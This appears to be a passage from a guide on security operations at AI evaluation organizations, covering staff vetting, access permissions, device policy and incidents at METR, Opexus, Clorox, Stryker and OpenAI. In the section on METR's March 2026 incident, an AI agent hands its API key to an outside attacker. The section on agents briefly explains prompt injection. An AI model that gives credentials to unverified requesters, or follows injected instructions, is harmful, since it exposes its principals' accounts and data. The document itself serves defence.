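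Onboarding requirements for a fellow should depend on what they will handle. Someone studying public models needs an identity check, a signed agreement and training on the first day. Someone joining the evaluation of an unreleased model needs the same checks as an employee, which operations staff can often finish between the offer and the start date. If they can't, the fellow should begin on a different project. The fellow's accounts should expire on their last day. They will still remember what they learned, and may go straight on to work for one of the developers whose models they tested, so they should learn few secrets.

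Contractors supplied by an agency are harder to check because the agency does the hiring. The FBI calls contract IT work a common way for North Korean workers to get jobs, and recommends that companies regularly audit the hiring practices of the staffing firms they use. That works when the agency is honest, but in the New Jersey case the defendants set up shell companies to make the workers appear to belong to legitimate businesses.

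In *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations*, independent researcher McKenzie (2026) describes using deception to infiltrate one group of workers. McKenzie alleges that a US agency supplying AI and engineering staff to startups was a front for the group. The group had recruited one woman for her spoken English and had her meet a client's chief executive within days. She had no technical skills, so other members did the technical work. This is one person's account, but the arrangement would deceive a client that relied on the agency's paperwork and a friendly interview.

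An evaluator that hires a contractor through an agency should check the contractor's identity itself and ask them to explain a piece of their own work live. A stand-in without technical skills would struggle with follow-up questions. If the agency refuses to allow direct contact, the evaluator should use another agency, or at least keep the contractor away from sensitive material.

A researcher who leaves an AI developer to join an evaluator may be entirely trustworthy and still owe the developer confidentiality. If they describe its training methods in a planning meeting, the evaluator acquires secrets that nobody agreed to share, possibly while it is also working with the developer's competitors. Even saying that the developer doesn't use a particular method reveals something about how it trains its models.

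Before the start date, operations staff can ask to see the confidentiality terms that still bind a new hire to a former employer, unless those terms are themselves secret, and send difficult clauses to a lawyer. The new hire should bring no files from the old job. Colleagues should be told not to ask for confidential information, since they will be tempted to. METR's rule about using only public information when commenting on developers gives the new hire an easy way to decline. It may be wise to keep new hires off evaluations of their former employer for a time, although this wastes some of the knowledge that made them worth hiring. None of this should discourage them from reporting a danger to the public, since the law may protect such reports whatever the contract says.

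### Vetting and discrimination

Security checks can easily become a way to exclude foreigners. After the arrest at OpenAI, Palmer Luckey of the weapons maker Anduril and the investor Shaun Maguire argued that the industry should focus on hiring US citizens, according to the Washington Post article quoted by Slashdot. OpenAI employees discussed whether the government might press the company not to hire foreign nationals. The Pentagon's chief technology officer had already cited Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China as one reason for the department's dispute with the company.

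Such a policy would prevent AI safety organizations from hiring many good researchers. Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, said in April 2026 that only half of the world's 300 top AI researchers were American. Some governments do put pressure on their citizens abroad, especially those with family at home, and supporters of tighter hiring rules can argue that employers would be naive to ignore this. But nationality is a poor way to find the few people affected. Screening by nationality would also have missed much of the fraud described above, in which applicants used the names of real Americans, and it would not have excluded Edward Snowden, an American with a top secret clearance.

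US federal law generally forbids employers to reject applicants because of their national origin. An employer that demanded extra documents only from applicants with foreign names would risk a discrimination claim. In its advice on the North Korean scheme, the law firm Alston & Bird (2025) told companies to balance protection against fraud with proper vetting. It also told them to follow the rules for Form I-9, on which employers record that a new hire may work in the United States, and for E-Verify, the government's online system for confirming it.

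The best reply to the objection is to base the checks on the role. Everyone who will use an unreleased model goes through the same identity check, background check and declaration of interests, wherever they were born, and someone who works only with public data answers fewer questions. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens also tie screening to access. An organization should write down the checks for each role before it sees any applications, so that a manager cannot add one for a particular candidate.

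The same rules can still be harder for some applicants to meet. A university in another country may take weeks to confirm a degree, and some countries make criminal records difficult to obtain. Operations staff can start those checks earlier, accept other evidence where a record is unavailable, and let the researcher begin work on public material while the checks are pending.

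## Granting, reviewing and removing access

Before a researcher who has passed the hiring checks can access an unreleased model, someone must request permission, someone else must approve the request, and an administrator must change a setting. The permission then lasts until someone removes it, which may be long after the work that justified it has finished.

### The life of a permission

A permission goes through six stages: request, approval, grant, use, review and removal. Suppose a researcher joins the evaluation of an unreleased model. The project lead sends a request naming the researcher, the model and the reason. An approver decides whether the project needs another person. An administrator grants the permission by adding the researcher to a group on the testing platform, and logs record the researcher's use of it. Every few months, someone carries out an access review, checking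 whether each person on the list still needs the permissions they hold. The administrator removes the permission when the evaluation ends, or earlier if the researcher changes projects or leaves.

A researcher who can't open a model complains quickly, but nobody complains about a permission that should have ended last month. Removing access therefore needs a prompt, such as an expiry date, a checklist or a review. It helps if the original request recorded a reason and an end date, so that a reviewer who finds an unfamiliar name on a list a year later doesn't have to guess whether that person still needs access.

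Under role-based access, a person's permissions depend on their job. METR's 2025 audit lists user, administrator and no-access roles, with separate ones for system administration and billing. Two engineers who join a year apart get the same permissions, and an administrator can withdraw all of an engineer's permissions by removing their role. But roles are often too broad for secret material. If a "researcher" role covered every unreleased model, most of METR's research staff could query models they never work on.

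Per-project access gives a permission only to the people working on a named project. Time-limited access expires on a set date unless someone renews it. An evaluator can combine these with role-based access, so that a researcher gets email and chat through their role and the model through the project, with access to the model expiring on the project's planned end date. Evaluations often overrun, though, and losing access partway through can ruin a test that has been running for two days. Warning the project lead a few days ahead, and letting them extend access with a one-line reply, avoids most of this trouble.

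### Where least privilege comes from

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the classic statement of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) and compared it to the military's "need-to-know" rule. They mainly wanted to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so restricting people's access doesn't imply distrust of them. Least privilege also makes investigations easier, because an investigator has far fewer logs to read if five people could have leaked a transcript than if thirty could.

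Another of their principles is that a system should refuse access unless someone has explicitly allowed it. An administrator's mistake then usually locks out a legitimate user, who soon reports it. If the system instead allows everything except what someone has forbidden, the same kind of mistake lets the wrong person in and may go unnoticed.

The other principle is that the system should check permission every time someone uses a protected object, not only when they first log in. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of programs that save time by remembering an earlier check, because the user's permissions may have changed since.

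### METR's layers for an unreleased model

METR's description of its security in February 2026 follows these principles fairly closely. A researcher who wants to use an unreleased model must pass several checks in order.

1. **Central sign-in.** The identity provider accepts only FIDO2 logins, such as those with a hardware key.
2. **Approved device.** Most services also refuse logins from a computer that METR has not approved in advance.
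3. **VPN.** The researcher signs in again to reach METR's internal network. The addresses that accept questions for the model exist only on private sections of that network, so a person on the open internet can't send them anything.
4. **Authorization of each request.** The internal relay checks a token, a piece of data that shows what its holder may do, before it passes a question to the model.
5. **Transcript permissions.** The testing platform shows researchers only the transcripts of models they have permission to use.

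Sign-in, device approval and the VPN mainly keep out outsiders. An ordinary METR employee can pass all three, and so could an attacker who had taken over that employee's laptop. Only the relay and the transcript permissions distinguish the evaluation team from other employees, so the list of people assigned to each model has to be accurate.

Transcripts need their own permission because they remain after access to the model ends. A developer can cancel the API key on the last day of an evaluation, but the model's answers stay on METR's servers until somebody deletes them. The permission check also depends on transcripts being filed correctly, and filing had already failed when the bug in METR's transcript viewer exposed sensitive results in May 2026. METR (2026) called that incident and the theft of its API key two months earlier near-misses, and spent more on security afterwards.

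These layers also determine how quickly an administrator can cut someone off. Disabling an account in the identity provider blocks every new login that depends on it, but may not end open sessions or cancel credentials that work without the provider. For example, the audit lists SSH keys, files that let a person log in to a server directly, among the accepted ways to reach METR's production systems. Tokens can also delay removal. If a relay relies on permissions written into the token at login, a removed researcher keeps their access until the token expires, whereas removal takes effect at once if the relay looks up the user's current permissions at each request. Administrators can find out which happens by removing a test account and trying to use it.

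### Three days or three months

METR has two procedures for removing access that people no longer need. When an employee leaves, operations staff work through a termination checklist and have three days to remove the person's access to every system covered by the audit. METR also reviews users' access and roles every quarter and tracks each required change until someone has made it.

Exposure depends on how many people can reach the model or its transcripts and for how long, so it can be measured in person-days. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the 30 staff, which is roughly METR's size in 2025. If all 30 have access throughout a 20-day evaluation, exposure is 30 × 20 = 600 person-days. Limiting access to five assigned researchers cuts it by five-sixths, to 5 × 20 = 100 person-days.

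That reduction depends on all five permissions ending on the last day. The table, which counts a quarter as 90 days, shows what late removal would add.

| Mistake | Longest it can last | Added exposure at worst |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher leaves METR, and operations staff take the full three days | 3 days | 3 person-days |
| One researcher moves to another project and keeps access until the next quarterly review | 90 days | 90 person-days |
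| All five keep access after the evaluation until the next quarterly review | 90 days | 450 person-days |

In the worst case, exposure is 100 + 450 = 550 person-days, almost as much as giving the whole organization access for the evaluation alone. If evaluations end at random times between reviews, the average wait for the next review is 45 days and total exposure averages 325 person-days. Even if a quarterly review catches every error, the delay before it can therefore undo much of the benefit of choosing a small team.

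The three-day rule applies only to people who leave METR, so it does not remove access from those who stay and change projects. An expiry date on each project permission would help, as would making the project lead responsible for closing the team's access on the project's final day. The rule also covers less than it might seem to, because the audit excludes developers' test environments and accounts outside the production system. A good checklist should include both.

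Person-days are a crude measure because they treat every employee as equally risky and ignore how much each can take. They also leave out administrators who could add themselves to the project. Counting two such administrators who are not on the team raises the original 100 person-days to 140. A smaller team also means that a colleague outside it who might have fixed a broken test in ten minutes can't look at it.

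Reviews also depend on how carefully people do them. A manager who receives a list of 200 permissions will probably approve them all. Shorter lists help, and so does showing when each person last used a permission. The administrator can also remove any permission that nobody justifies within a week, since a researcher who still needs it will soon ask for it back.

### An account left open at Opexus

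Three days is far too long for some departures. Opexus is a Washington company whose software US federal agencies use to manage records requests and investigations. During a remote meeting on February 18, 2025, it dismissed twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, who worked on those systems. According to the federal indictment later that year, the company had cut off Sohaib's access, but Muneeb's account still worked.

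Prosecutors alleged that Muneeb began using it within minutes and deleted about 96 databases of government information, including one that belonged to the Department of Homeland Security. He also allegedly asked an AI tool how to clear the logs. Both brothers had pleaded guilty in 2015 to charges that included conspiring to break into government computers, so the case also raises questions about hiring. But even after a poor hiring decision, a correct termination checklist would have prevented the alleged deletions.

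The Opexus case shows that an angry employee who knows where everything is can do most of the damage in the first hour an account is left open, yet an hour hardly counts in the person-day calculation. A deadline in days suits a researcher who gives a month's notice and leaves on good terms. For a dismissal, the administrator should close the accounts just before or during the meeting, end any open sessions, and have a colleague confirm that the person can no longer log in. Operations staff usually know about a dismissal before IT does, so they have to tell the administrator the exact time in advance and in confidence. When two people leave together, each needs a separate checklist.

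An evaluator could restore deleted transcripts from a backup that the departing employee could not reach, but it could not restore the secrecy of any transcripts the employee had copied.

### Password resets at Clorox

A help desk can also give the wrong person access without creating a new permission. Clorox, which makes cleaning products, suffered a cyberattack in August 2023 that disrupted its production. In July 2025 it sued Cognizant, the outsourcing company that ran its help desk. The complaint alleges that an attacker phoned the help desk, pretended to be an employee and asked for a new password, and that the agents provided it without checking who was calling and also reset the additional login protections. Clorox says the attacker then used the same trick to take over an IT security employee's account. It put its losses at about $380 million.

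Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it had performed reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. It blamed the damage on Clorox's inept defenses. The complaint is one party's account, but the two positions are compatible, since an agent may have reset a password carelessly and Clorox's defenses may also have been too weak to contain an intruder who got in that way.

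Resetting an employee's login deserves as much care as granting new access, because it gives all of the employee's existing permissions to whoever requested the reset. If that person is an impostor, an access review won't catch the error, since the employee is supposed to have those permissions. The risk remains with hardware keys, because employees sometimes lose them and an attacker who can't copy a key may phone the administrator and claim to be an employee who has lost one.

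An evaluator can issue two security keys to each employee on the first day, so that most people who lose one never need a reset. For the rest, the administrator can call the employee back on a number already on file and hold a video call with a colleague who knows the employee well. The evaluator could reasonably require anyone with access to an unreleased model to collect the replacement in person, even if that takes a day of work. The system should also notify the employee and their manager of every reset, so that an employee who didn't request one can report it.

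### Reducing standing access

Standing access is permission that stays in force whether or not anyone is using it. If an engineer who repairs a storage system once a month has standing access, the engineer, or anyone who steals the engineer's credentials, can open the system on any day of the year. Under the alternative, often called just-in-time access, the engineer requests permission when a repair is needed and loses it a few hours later. Ten engineers with standing access for a year create 3,650 person-days of exposure, compared with 120 if each has access on only one day a month.

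In April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security, which took priority over research where necessary. Anthropic explained that its Mythos model was now capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that its internal use of AI agents had outgrown its existing access controls. The company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or customer data. It also blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity.

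The work required Anthropic to move roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic's description of the work doesn't include how many accounts it removed or how many remain, so outsiders can't judge how much the effort reduced its exposure. The episode is still useful evidence that standing access accumulates even at a company with a large security team, and that removing it later takes far more effort than setting an expiry date at the start.

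Automated accounts are easy to overlook because termination checklists are triggered only when an employee leaves. A backup program or an AI agent needs credentials, sometimes with wider permissions than any one employee has. Each such account should have a named human owner. When the owner leaves, the checklist should require someone else to take over the account or close it.

Just-in-time access has limits. An attacker who controls an engineer's laptop can wait for the engineer to request access, or submit a plausible request. A storage system may also fail at night when no approver is awake, so many organizations keep an emergency account that alerts several people whenever anyone uses it. A 30-person nonprofit doesn't need an elaborate request system and could start by removing administrators' everyday access to sensitive transcripts and letting them restore it when something breaks,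 with an alert to a colleague.

### How much access an evaluator needs

Least privilege limits people to the access their job requires. It doesn't justify giving evaluators less than they need, although deciding what they need is difficult. An evaluator with too little access to do its job may wrongly reassure the public about a dangerous model.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access. They believe these correspond to the standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice, which does not define the word in detail.

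| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the chain of thought | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2, "grey-box" | See some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words | Substantial | A large improvement in ability |
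| AL3, "white-box" | See all of the internals and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

The main argument for giving evaluators more access is that it reduces false negatives, where a test fails to find a dangerous ability. A model may refuse a question because of its safeguards, and an evaluator who sees only the refusal can't tell whether the model could have answered. Testing a version without safeguards helps show whether it could. Reading the chain of thought can help distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that won't. Evaluators can also attack a model more effectively if they can see its internal activity. More access can reduce false alarms too, because evaluators can rerun doubtful tests and interpret the results with more context.

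Charnock and colleagues found that evaluation periods ranged from less than a week before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had under a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A short evaluation reduces exposure but leaves little time to design new tests or repair broken ones.

Limited access to a model can leave evaluators unsure how capable it is. In June 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 through an API on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). The results fitted a roughly steady trend of improvement, and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic supported that reading. METR also said it needed more hard tasks, so better access alone would not have solved the problem.

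Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, and that many depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it made this argument, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But its point about procedures is hard to dispute, because no test of a model can show how its developer uses it.

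Written reports provide some of this information, with a different weakness. Reviewers who see only a company's report can find gaps in its argument, but they have little chance of finding a problem the company itself has missed. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal report, and they called their review relatively lightweight.

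Greater access also carries risks. An evaluator given a version of the model that refuses nothing could misuse it to plan a cyberattack. The probabilities available through grey-box access can reveal details of the model's size and design. Someone who can retrain a model and study its safeguards may learn how to defeat them. An evaluator that works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

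Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods already common in other industries. Developers can provide some grey-box and white-box tools through an API, so that the evaluator never handles the weights. They can create accounts that expire automatically, record which files each person opens, and provide the most sensitive documents in a supervised reading room. This takes staff time at the developer, and the paper suggests appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation. Some newer privacy tools are less practical so far. For example, secure enclaves, which let people run computations on data without seeing it, still require every party to be online at once.

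### Employee-like access at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees much broader access than an API test provides. According to EconoTimes, they can use the company's internal tools and see roughly as much as its own risk assessment teams do. METR may publish its findings, subject to redactions in agreed categories. Anthropic said the aim was to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

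The arrangement goes further than the access METR had for its *Frontier Risk Report* earlier in the year. Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to match it.

In its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain about it. Access to the evidence still let METR judge how uncertain to be, which an outside reader of a company report can't easily do.

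Because the evaluators are compared to a risk assessment team, Anthropic's administrators can start by copying that team's existing role. But that role will change. If the risk team gets access to a new database in January, someone must decide whether the METR employees get it too. If nobody decides, their access gradually becomes less like an employee's, even though no one chose to restrict it. An administrator might also copy a permission that the risk team no longer needs. The two organizations could keep a written list of the systems covered and review it together every month.

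Permissions can affect the evaluators' independence too. An administrator who takes a week to approve a request can delay an inconvenient finding, even without intending to. Logs of the files that METR employees open would show Anthropic which problems they are investigating. Anthropic needs such logs for security, because giving six more people broad access gives attackers six more targets. It could restrict the logs to the security team, so that the managers whose work METR is assessing can't see them. METR could record how long each request takes and publish the figures.

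METR's operations staff also have new work. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, so someone at METR has to ask staff about their investments before assigning them, and again later. METR also works with Anthropic's competitors. Embedded staff will learn things that colleagues on other evaluations should not hear, and METR can't use its internal permissions to protect what they learn on Anthropic's laptops. Its managers have to decide which other projects the six embedded staff may join, and whether to wait before assigning them to a rival developer.

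When one of the six resigns from METR, both organizations have to remove access. METR's operations staff can close the person's METR accounts within three days, but they can't close an Anthropic account, and Anthropic's administrators may not know that the person has left. If they found out only through a quarterly review, the person could keep employee-like access to Anthropic for up to 90 days. METR's termination checklist therefore needs a line telling staff to notify a named contact at Anthropic immediately, and to confirm that the account is closed and the laptop returned. An expiry date on the Anthropic account would limit the damage if somebody forgot.

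## Device policy and work on unmanaged machines

Permissions limit who can open a file, and device policy adds rules about which machines may access the organization's data and where staff may put that data and the credentials for it (passwords, keys and tokens).

An organization that only restricts which devices can open its systems leaves a large gap. Suppose an evaluator's staff can open email and transcripts only on approved laptops. A researcher can still copy an API key from one of those laptops to a server rented from Amazon. The key works directly with the AI developer's service, so the server never has to log in to the evaluator's systems, where its device would be checked. To forbid the copy, the evaluator needs a separate rule about where keys may go.

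That rule is harder to enforce because administrators can make a service refuse unknown laptops, but they can't see a server in a researcher's personal cloud account. The developer can help by accepting the key only from the evaluator's own network addresses, so a copy of the key on a rented server wouldn't work.

Both rules also matter when evaluators work inside a developer's office. METR's six visitors at Anthropic work on Anthropic's equipment, so they don't need to access Anthropic's data from METR's laptops. The two organizations still have to agree on what the visitors may record on those laptops afterwards.

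### How a managed laptop protects data

A managed device runs a program that regularly contacts a central management console. An administrator sets rules in the console, such as encrypting the disk or locking the screen after five minutes, and each device applies them and reports back. If someone loses a device, the administrator can usually lock or erase it remotely.

METR combines device management with several other controls. The table sets out what each can be expected to do.

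| Control | What it would stop | What it would not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Approved devices only | A thief who signs in from another computer with stolen credentials | An attacker who already controls an approved laptop |
| Forced updates | Attacks through flaws that the software's maker has fixed | Zero-days, and flaws in code that staff wrote themselves |
| Application allowlist | A harmful program that an employee downloads from a fake website | Harmful code that runs inside an approved program |
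| Browser-extension allowlist | An unapproved extension that copies the pages an employee reads | An approved extension that turns harmful after an update |
| Client-side encryption | Someone who obtains the file but has no authorized device | Malware on an authorized laptop, or a photograph of its screen |

An application allowlist checks each program against a list before it starts. This protects operations staff well because they use the same few programs every week, but it protects programmers less because they spend much of the day in tools such as Python, which run whatever code they are given.

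Browser extensions need their own list because many can read every page the user opens, including confidential transcripts. METR's separate browser profile for work lets employees keep a shopping extension in a personal profile, where it cannot read METR's pages.

With client-side encryption, the employee's device encrypts a file before sending it to Google, so Google stores only a version it can't read. Encrypting every file this way would be inconvenient, partly because Google couldn't search the files' text.

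METR's monitoring adds some protection after a control fails. Automated workflows scan program files for signs of malware and prompt employees to confirm new logins. But most of these controls work only on machines that METR manages, and in March 2026 attackers found an unmanaged one.

### METR's March 2026 incident

A METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server and controlling them through a web dashboard. The researcher had deliberately made the dashboard reachable from the internet, behind a Google login. The server also held an API key to METR's account for public models.

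METR describes the app as "vibe-coded," meaning an AI wrote it from the researcher's instructions. The app had a fail-open flaw, so a fault in its login check let everyone in. It gave no warning, and the system stayed open to the internet for several days.

METR suspects that the attacker found the server by searching lists of new websites for names that suggested AI agents. Certificate transparency, a public record of the certificates that websites use for encrypted connections, is one source of such lists. A new site can appear there soon after its owner sets it up, even if nobody has shared its address, so an obscure address offers little protection.

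The attacker then asked one of the agents for its API key and got it. They also added an SSH key so they could log in to the server again. Over three weeks, they used the API key to spend about $600,000 worth of credits. The model developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR did not lose that sum in cash, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* points out.

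METR's staff missed the theft partly because heavy use was normal. Their evaluations consume large amounts of model output, and work with unreleased models had accustomed them to strange error messages, including warnings about exceeding the developer's limits. Many of these were false alarms. Some users of METR's usage dashboard couldn't see the requests that the developer had refused for exceeding a limit. METR also wasn't paying for the credits and couldn't set a spending limit on the key.

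Once staff realized that no evaluation explained the increase, they traced it to the personal server. They revoked all of the researcher's access, shut the server down and replaced every credential on it. Canceling the API key alone would have left the attacker able to log in to the server. Staff also copied the server and the researcher's laptop for investigation, then wiped the laptop. METR informed the developer, and its security consultant, Calif, carried out a separate assessment. The investigation found that the attacker had taken only the one API key.

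The information barriers limited the damage. The researcher had no access to sensitive models or developers' secrets, so the server held no keys to them. If it had held a key to an unreleased model without safeguards, the attacker could have spent three weeks asking that model for help with cyberattacks.

METR has since "clarified and expanded" its rules on putting credentials or data on machines it doesn't own, which suggests that the earlier rules were unclear or incomplete. The new rules cover all employees and contractors. Researchers must also get a security review before putting an app on the public internet. A reviewer could catch many fail-open flaws by opening the app in a browser that isn't logged in, then deliberately breaking the login check and trying again. An automatic daily test from outside would help catch flaws that appear later.

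### What a spending alert would have changed

The attackers used $600,000 over 21 days, an average of about $28,600 a day. If they used the key at a steady rate, and an alert at the end of the first day had led METR to cancel it immediately, they would have taken about 5% of the eventual total. If that alert had arrived on a Friday evening and nobody had read it until Monday evening, the theft would have lasted four days and totaled about $114,300.

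The alert's threshold matters as much as having an alert. METR has not published daily figures, so the attackers may have started slowly. An alert for the whole account also has to allow for large evaluations. If METR had set the threshold at $100,000 a day to avoid false alarms, the thieves' average daily use alone would not have triggered it.

Separate keys for each researcher or project allow much lower alert thresholds. If a researcher normally uses $200 of credits a day, their key could trigger an alert at $1,000. At the average rate of the March theft, the attackers would have reached that amount in about 50 minutes. METR has added spending alerts to keys where possible and now monitors the keys for unusual use.

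Customers who pay for their credits eventually get a bill, but it may come too late to prevent a large loss. In *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, Maruccia describes a team of three developers in Mexico who reported that someone had used their Google key for two days in February 2026. They normally spent about $180 a month. The charges averaged roughly $1,700 an hour, so even a daily alert could have come after the thief had spent $41,000. A hard limit would have stopped the spending automatically, though it can also cut off a legitimate evaluation halfway through.

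Operations staff who pay invoices would normally question a sudden increase, but free credits may produce no invoice. An evaluator can ask the developer for a regular statement of usage at list prices and have finance staff check it as they would a bill.

### A poisoned software package at OpenAI

Attackers can also get onto an employee's device through software the employee has good reason to install. Programmers routinely use packages, which are code that other people have written and shared. In the spring of 2026, the hacking group TeamPCP distributed 84 malicious packages connected to TanStack, a set of open-source tools for web developers. According to *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages* (Paganini, 2026), the group compromised genuine packages by abusing weaknesses in the publishing process. A programmer who checked that a package came from its usual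 publisher might therefore have found nothing wrong.

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware reached two employees' devices, got into some of the source-code repositories those employees could access, and stole a limited number of credentials. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data or production systems, or that anyone had misused the credentials.

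The repositories also held signing certificates, which show that an app comes from OpenAI. A criminal might have used one to pass off a fake version of ChatGPT as genuine. OpenAI found no malicious software signed in its name but decided to replace the certificates. As a result of the infection of two devices, users of its Mac apps had to install new versions by June 12.

OpenAI was already introducing a defense against this kind of attack. After an earlier incident involving Axios, another open-source library, it had sped up the rollout of several controls, including a setting called minimumReleaseAge that makes a computer refuse any package version published too recently. The delay gives other people time to discover that a new version is malicious. The two employees' devices didn't yet have the updated settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download.

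A company with thousands of devices has some reason to introduce a new setting in stages, since a mistake could stop everyone working. An evaluator with 30 laptops could test the setting on two of them in the morning and apply it to the rest that afternoon. The management console can then list any laptop that still lacks it. If the rollout has to take longer, administrators should start with the laptops of people who install packages most often or can open the most sensitive repositories.

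An administrator can install operating system updates immediately and still hold new package versions for a week. A security update to an operating system often draws attention to the flaw it fixes, so each day of delay helps attackers. A new package version may contain no urgent fix, but the administrator should have a quick way to approve one that fixes a serious flaw.

Evaluators can also keep keys out of their code. Anyone who can read a repository can read the keys in it, and so can any malware on their laptops. A secrets manager can release a key only to the program that needs it.

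### AI agents with a user's permissions

An AI agent on a researcher's laptop often runs with the researcher's permissions. It can read the same folders, run commands and sometimes use websites where the researcher is logged in. Its actions pass the sign-in and device checks because they come from an approved person's session on an approved laptop. An application allowlist can block the agent entirely, but it does little to limit which files the agent reads once an administrator has approved it.

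The agent may delete or publish the wrong file by mistake. An attacker can also manipulate it through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or document that the agent then follows as though the researcher had written them. METR's attacker could give the agent orders directly through the open dashboard, so they didn't have to hide the instruction.

Under least privilege, an agent should get less access than its user. It can run in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that contains only the files for one project. It can also have its own credentials, which expire after a few hours and carry a low spending limit. Separate credentials make it much easier to tell from the logs whether the agent or the researcher took an action, such as deleting a folder.

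An agent can use a model without holding an API key by sending its requests to a relay on another machine, which adds the key and passes them to the developer. If METR's researcher had used this arrangement, the attacker could still have sent requests from the server while it was running, but couldn't have taken the key elsewhere. The relay's logs would also have shown METR which server was responsible.

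Some actions should wait for a person's approval, such as putting an app on the public internet, sending files outside the organization or changing who can read them. The list should be short, because a researcher who has to approve every command will soon stop reading the requests.

Evaluators face an additional problem because their staff use agents made by the companies they evaluate. If a researcher asks one company's coding agent to summarize transcripts from a rival's unreleased model, the agent will normally send those transcripts to the first company's servers. This would break the evaluator's promise of confidentiality, even though nobody had attacked its systems and the researcher was allowed to read every file. An evaluator should therefore decide which agents may handle each category of its data. For transcripts from an unreleased model, it could use an agent that the model's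 developer has approved, or an open-weight model on its own servers, though the open-weight model may do the job less well.

### The management console as a target

An administrator can use a management console to change every laptop in an organization within minutes, and so can an attacker who takes over the administrator's account.

On March 11, 2026, a cyberattack hit Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) reported that the attack disrupted the company's internal Microsoft systems, affecting orders, manufacturing and shipping. Shipping delays postponed procedures for some patients who needed personalized implants. Unit 42, the security firm that Stryker hired to investigate, confirmed in *Stryker Corporation Partner and Customer Connections to the Stryker Environment* (2026) that the attack had affected the company's identity provider, servers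 and workstations.

A week after the attack, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, cited it in a warning about attackers who misuse legitimate device-management software. The warning, to which Microsoft and Stryker contributed, supports the basic explanation of the attack but doesn't describe each step. *Stryker Hit by Cyberattack via Microsoft Systems*, from ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cybersecurity response team, gives more detail based on preliminary analysis. It reports that the attackers took over administrators' accounts, created new accounts with the widest administrative powers and sent commands to erase devices through Intune, Microsoft's management console.

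A source told the news site BleepingComputer that the attackers erased nearly 80,000 devices in three hours, according to a copy of its article on Fixed Intel. Cybersecurity Dive refers only to thousands of devices. It also reports that Stryker told regulators the attack had a material effect on its first-quarter earnings. Investigators later found that the attackers had used a malicious file to hide their activity, though the file could not spread. The attackers apparently didn't need a virus to erase the devices, because the console could send a genuine erase command.

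An evaluator that keeps its files in the cloud and has good backups could recover fairly quickly from losing 30 laptops. It should worry more about an attacker who uses the console quietly, because staff would notice blank laptops immediately but may never notice an extra program running in the background. The attacker could add a spying program to the allowlist, install it on every researcher's laptop and copy transcripts for months.

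CISA recommends giving each administrator only the powers their daily work requires, and limiting which users and devices those powers cover. It also recommends login methods that resist phishing, and approval from a second administrator's account for major actions such as erasing devices or running scripts on them.

Requiring a second approval could fail against attackers like those who hit Stryker, who reportedly created new administrator accounts, because they could request an action from one account and approve it from another. Creating an administrator should therefore require approval from an existing one and send several people an alert that the new administrator can't turn off. A small evaluator could also keep a spare laptop that the console doesn't manage, with no sensitive data on it, so that its administrators have a working machine if an attacker erases all the others.

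Some Stryker employees had enrolled personal devices in the company's system and lost personal data in the attack, according to the same BleepingComputer article. Employees who hear of this may reasonably refuse to let an employer manage their phones. The employer can provide work phones, or use a form of management that controls only the work apps and can't erase anything else.

A console is still worth having because, without one, an administrator would have to check every laptop by hand for the latest updates and would have no quick way to lock a stolen laptop.

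### When strict rules drive work elsewhere

Researchers often object that locked-down machines slow their work, because they have to wait for an administrator to approve new tools. If 20 researchers each lose ten minutes a day this way, together they lose more than three hours. Some will move their experiments to a personal laptop or a rented server, where the organization can't install updates or read the logs, so strict rules can leave the organization less secure than moderate ones.

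METR hasn't explained why its researcher used a personal server, so the March incident is not clear evidence for this objection. The incident does show how much protection an organization loses when work moves to machines it doesn't manage, since METR's laptop controls couldn't protect that server.

To reduce friction, METR applies lighter rules to less sensitive work. The March theft involved work of this kind, and METR lost free credits rather than secrets, which is roughly the result such a policy should produce when something goes wrong. Even so, METR decided that some rules, including those on where staff may put credentials, had to apply to everyone.

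Lighter rules also depend on people sorting data correctly, which they sometimes fail to do. In METR's May incident, for example, sensitive results turned up in a database meant for less sensitive ones. One precaution is to give researchers on sensitive projects a second, less restricted laptop for public work, with no access to the sensitive systems. The laptop costs little compared with their salaries, but carrying two is a nuisance, and people in a hurry may use the wrong one.

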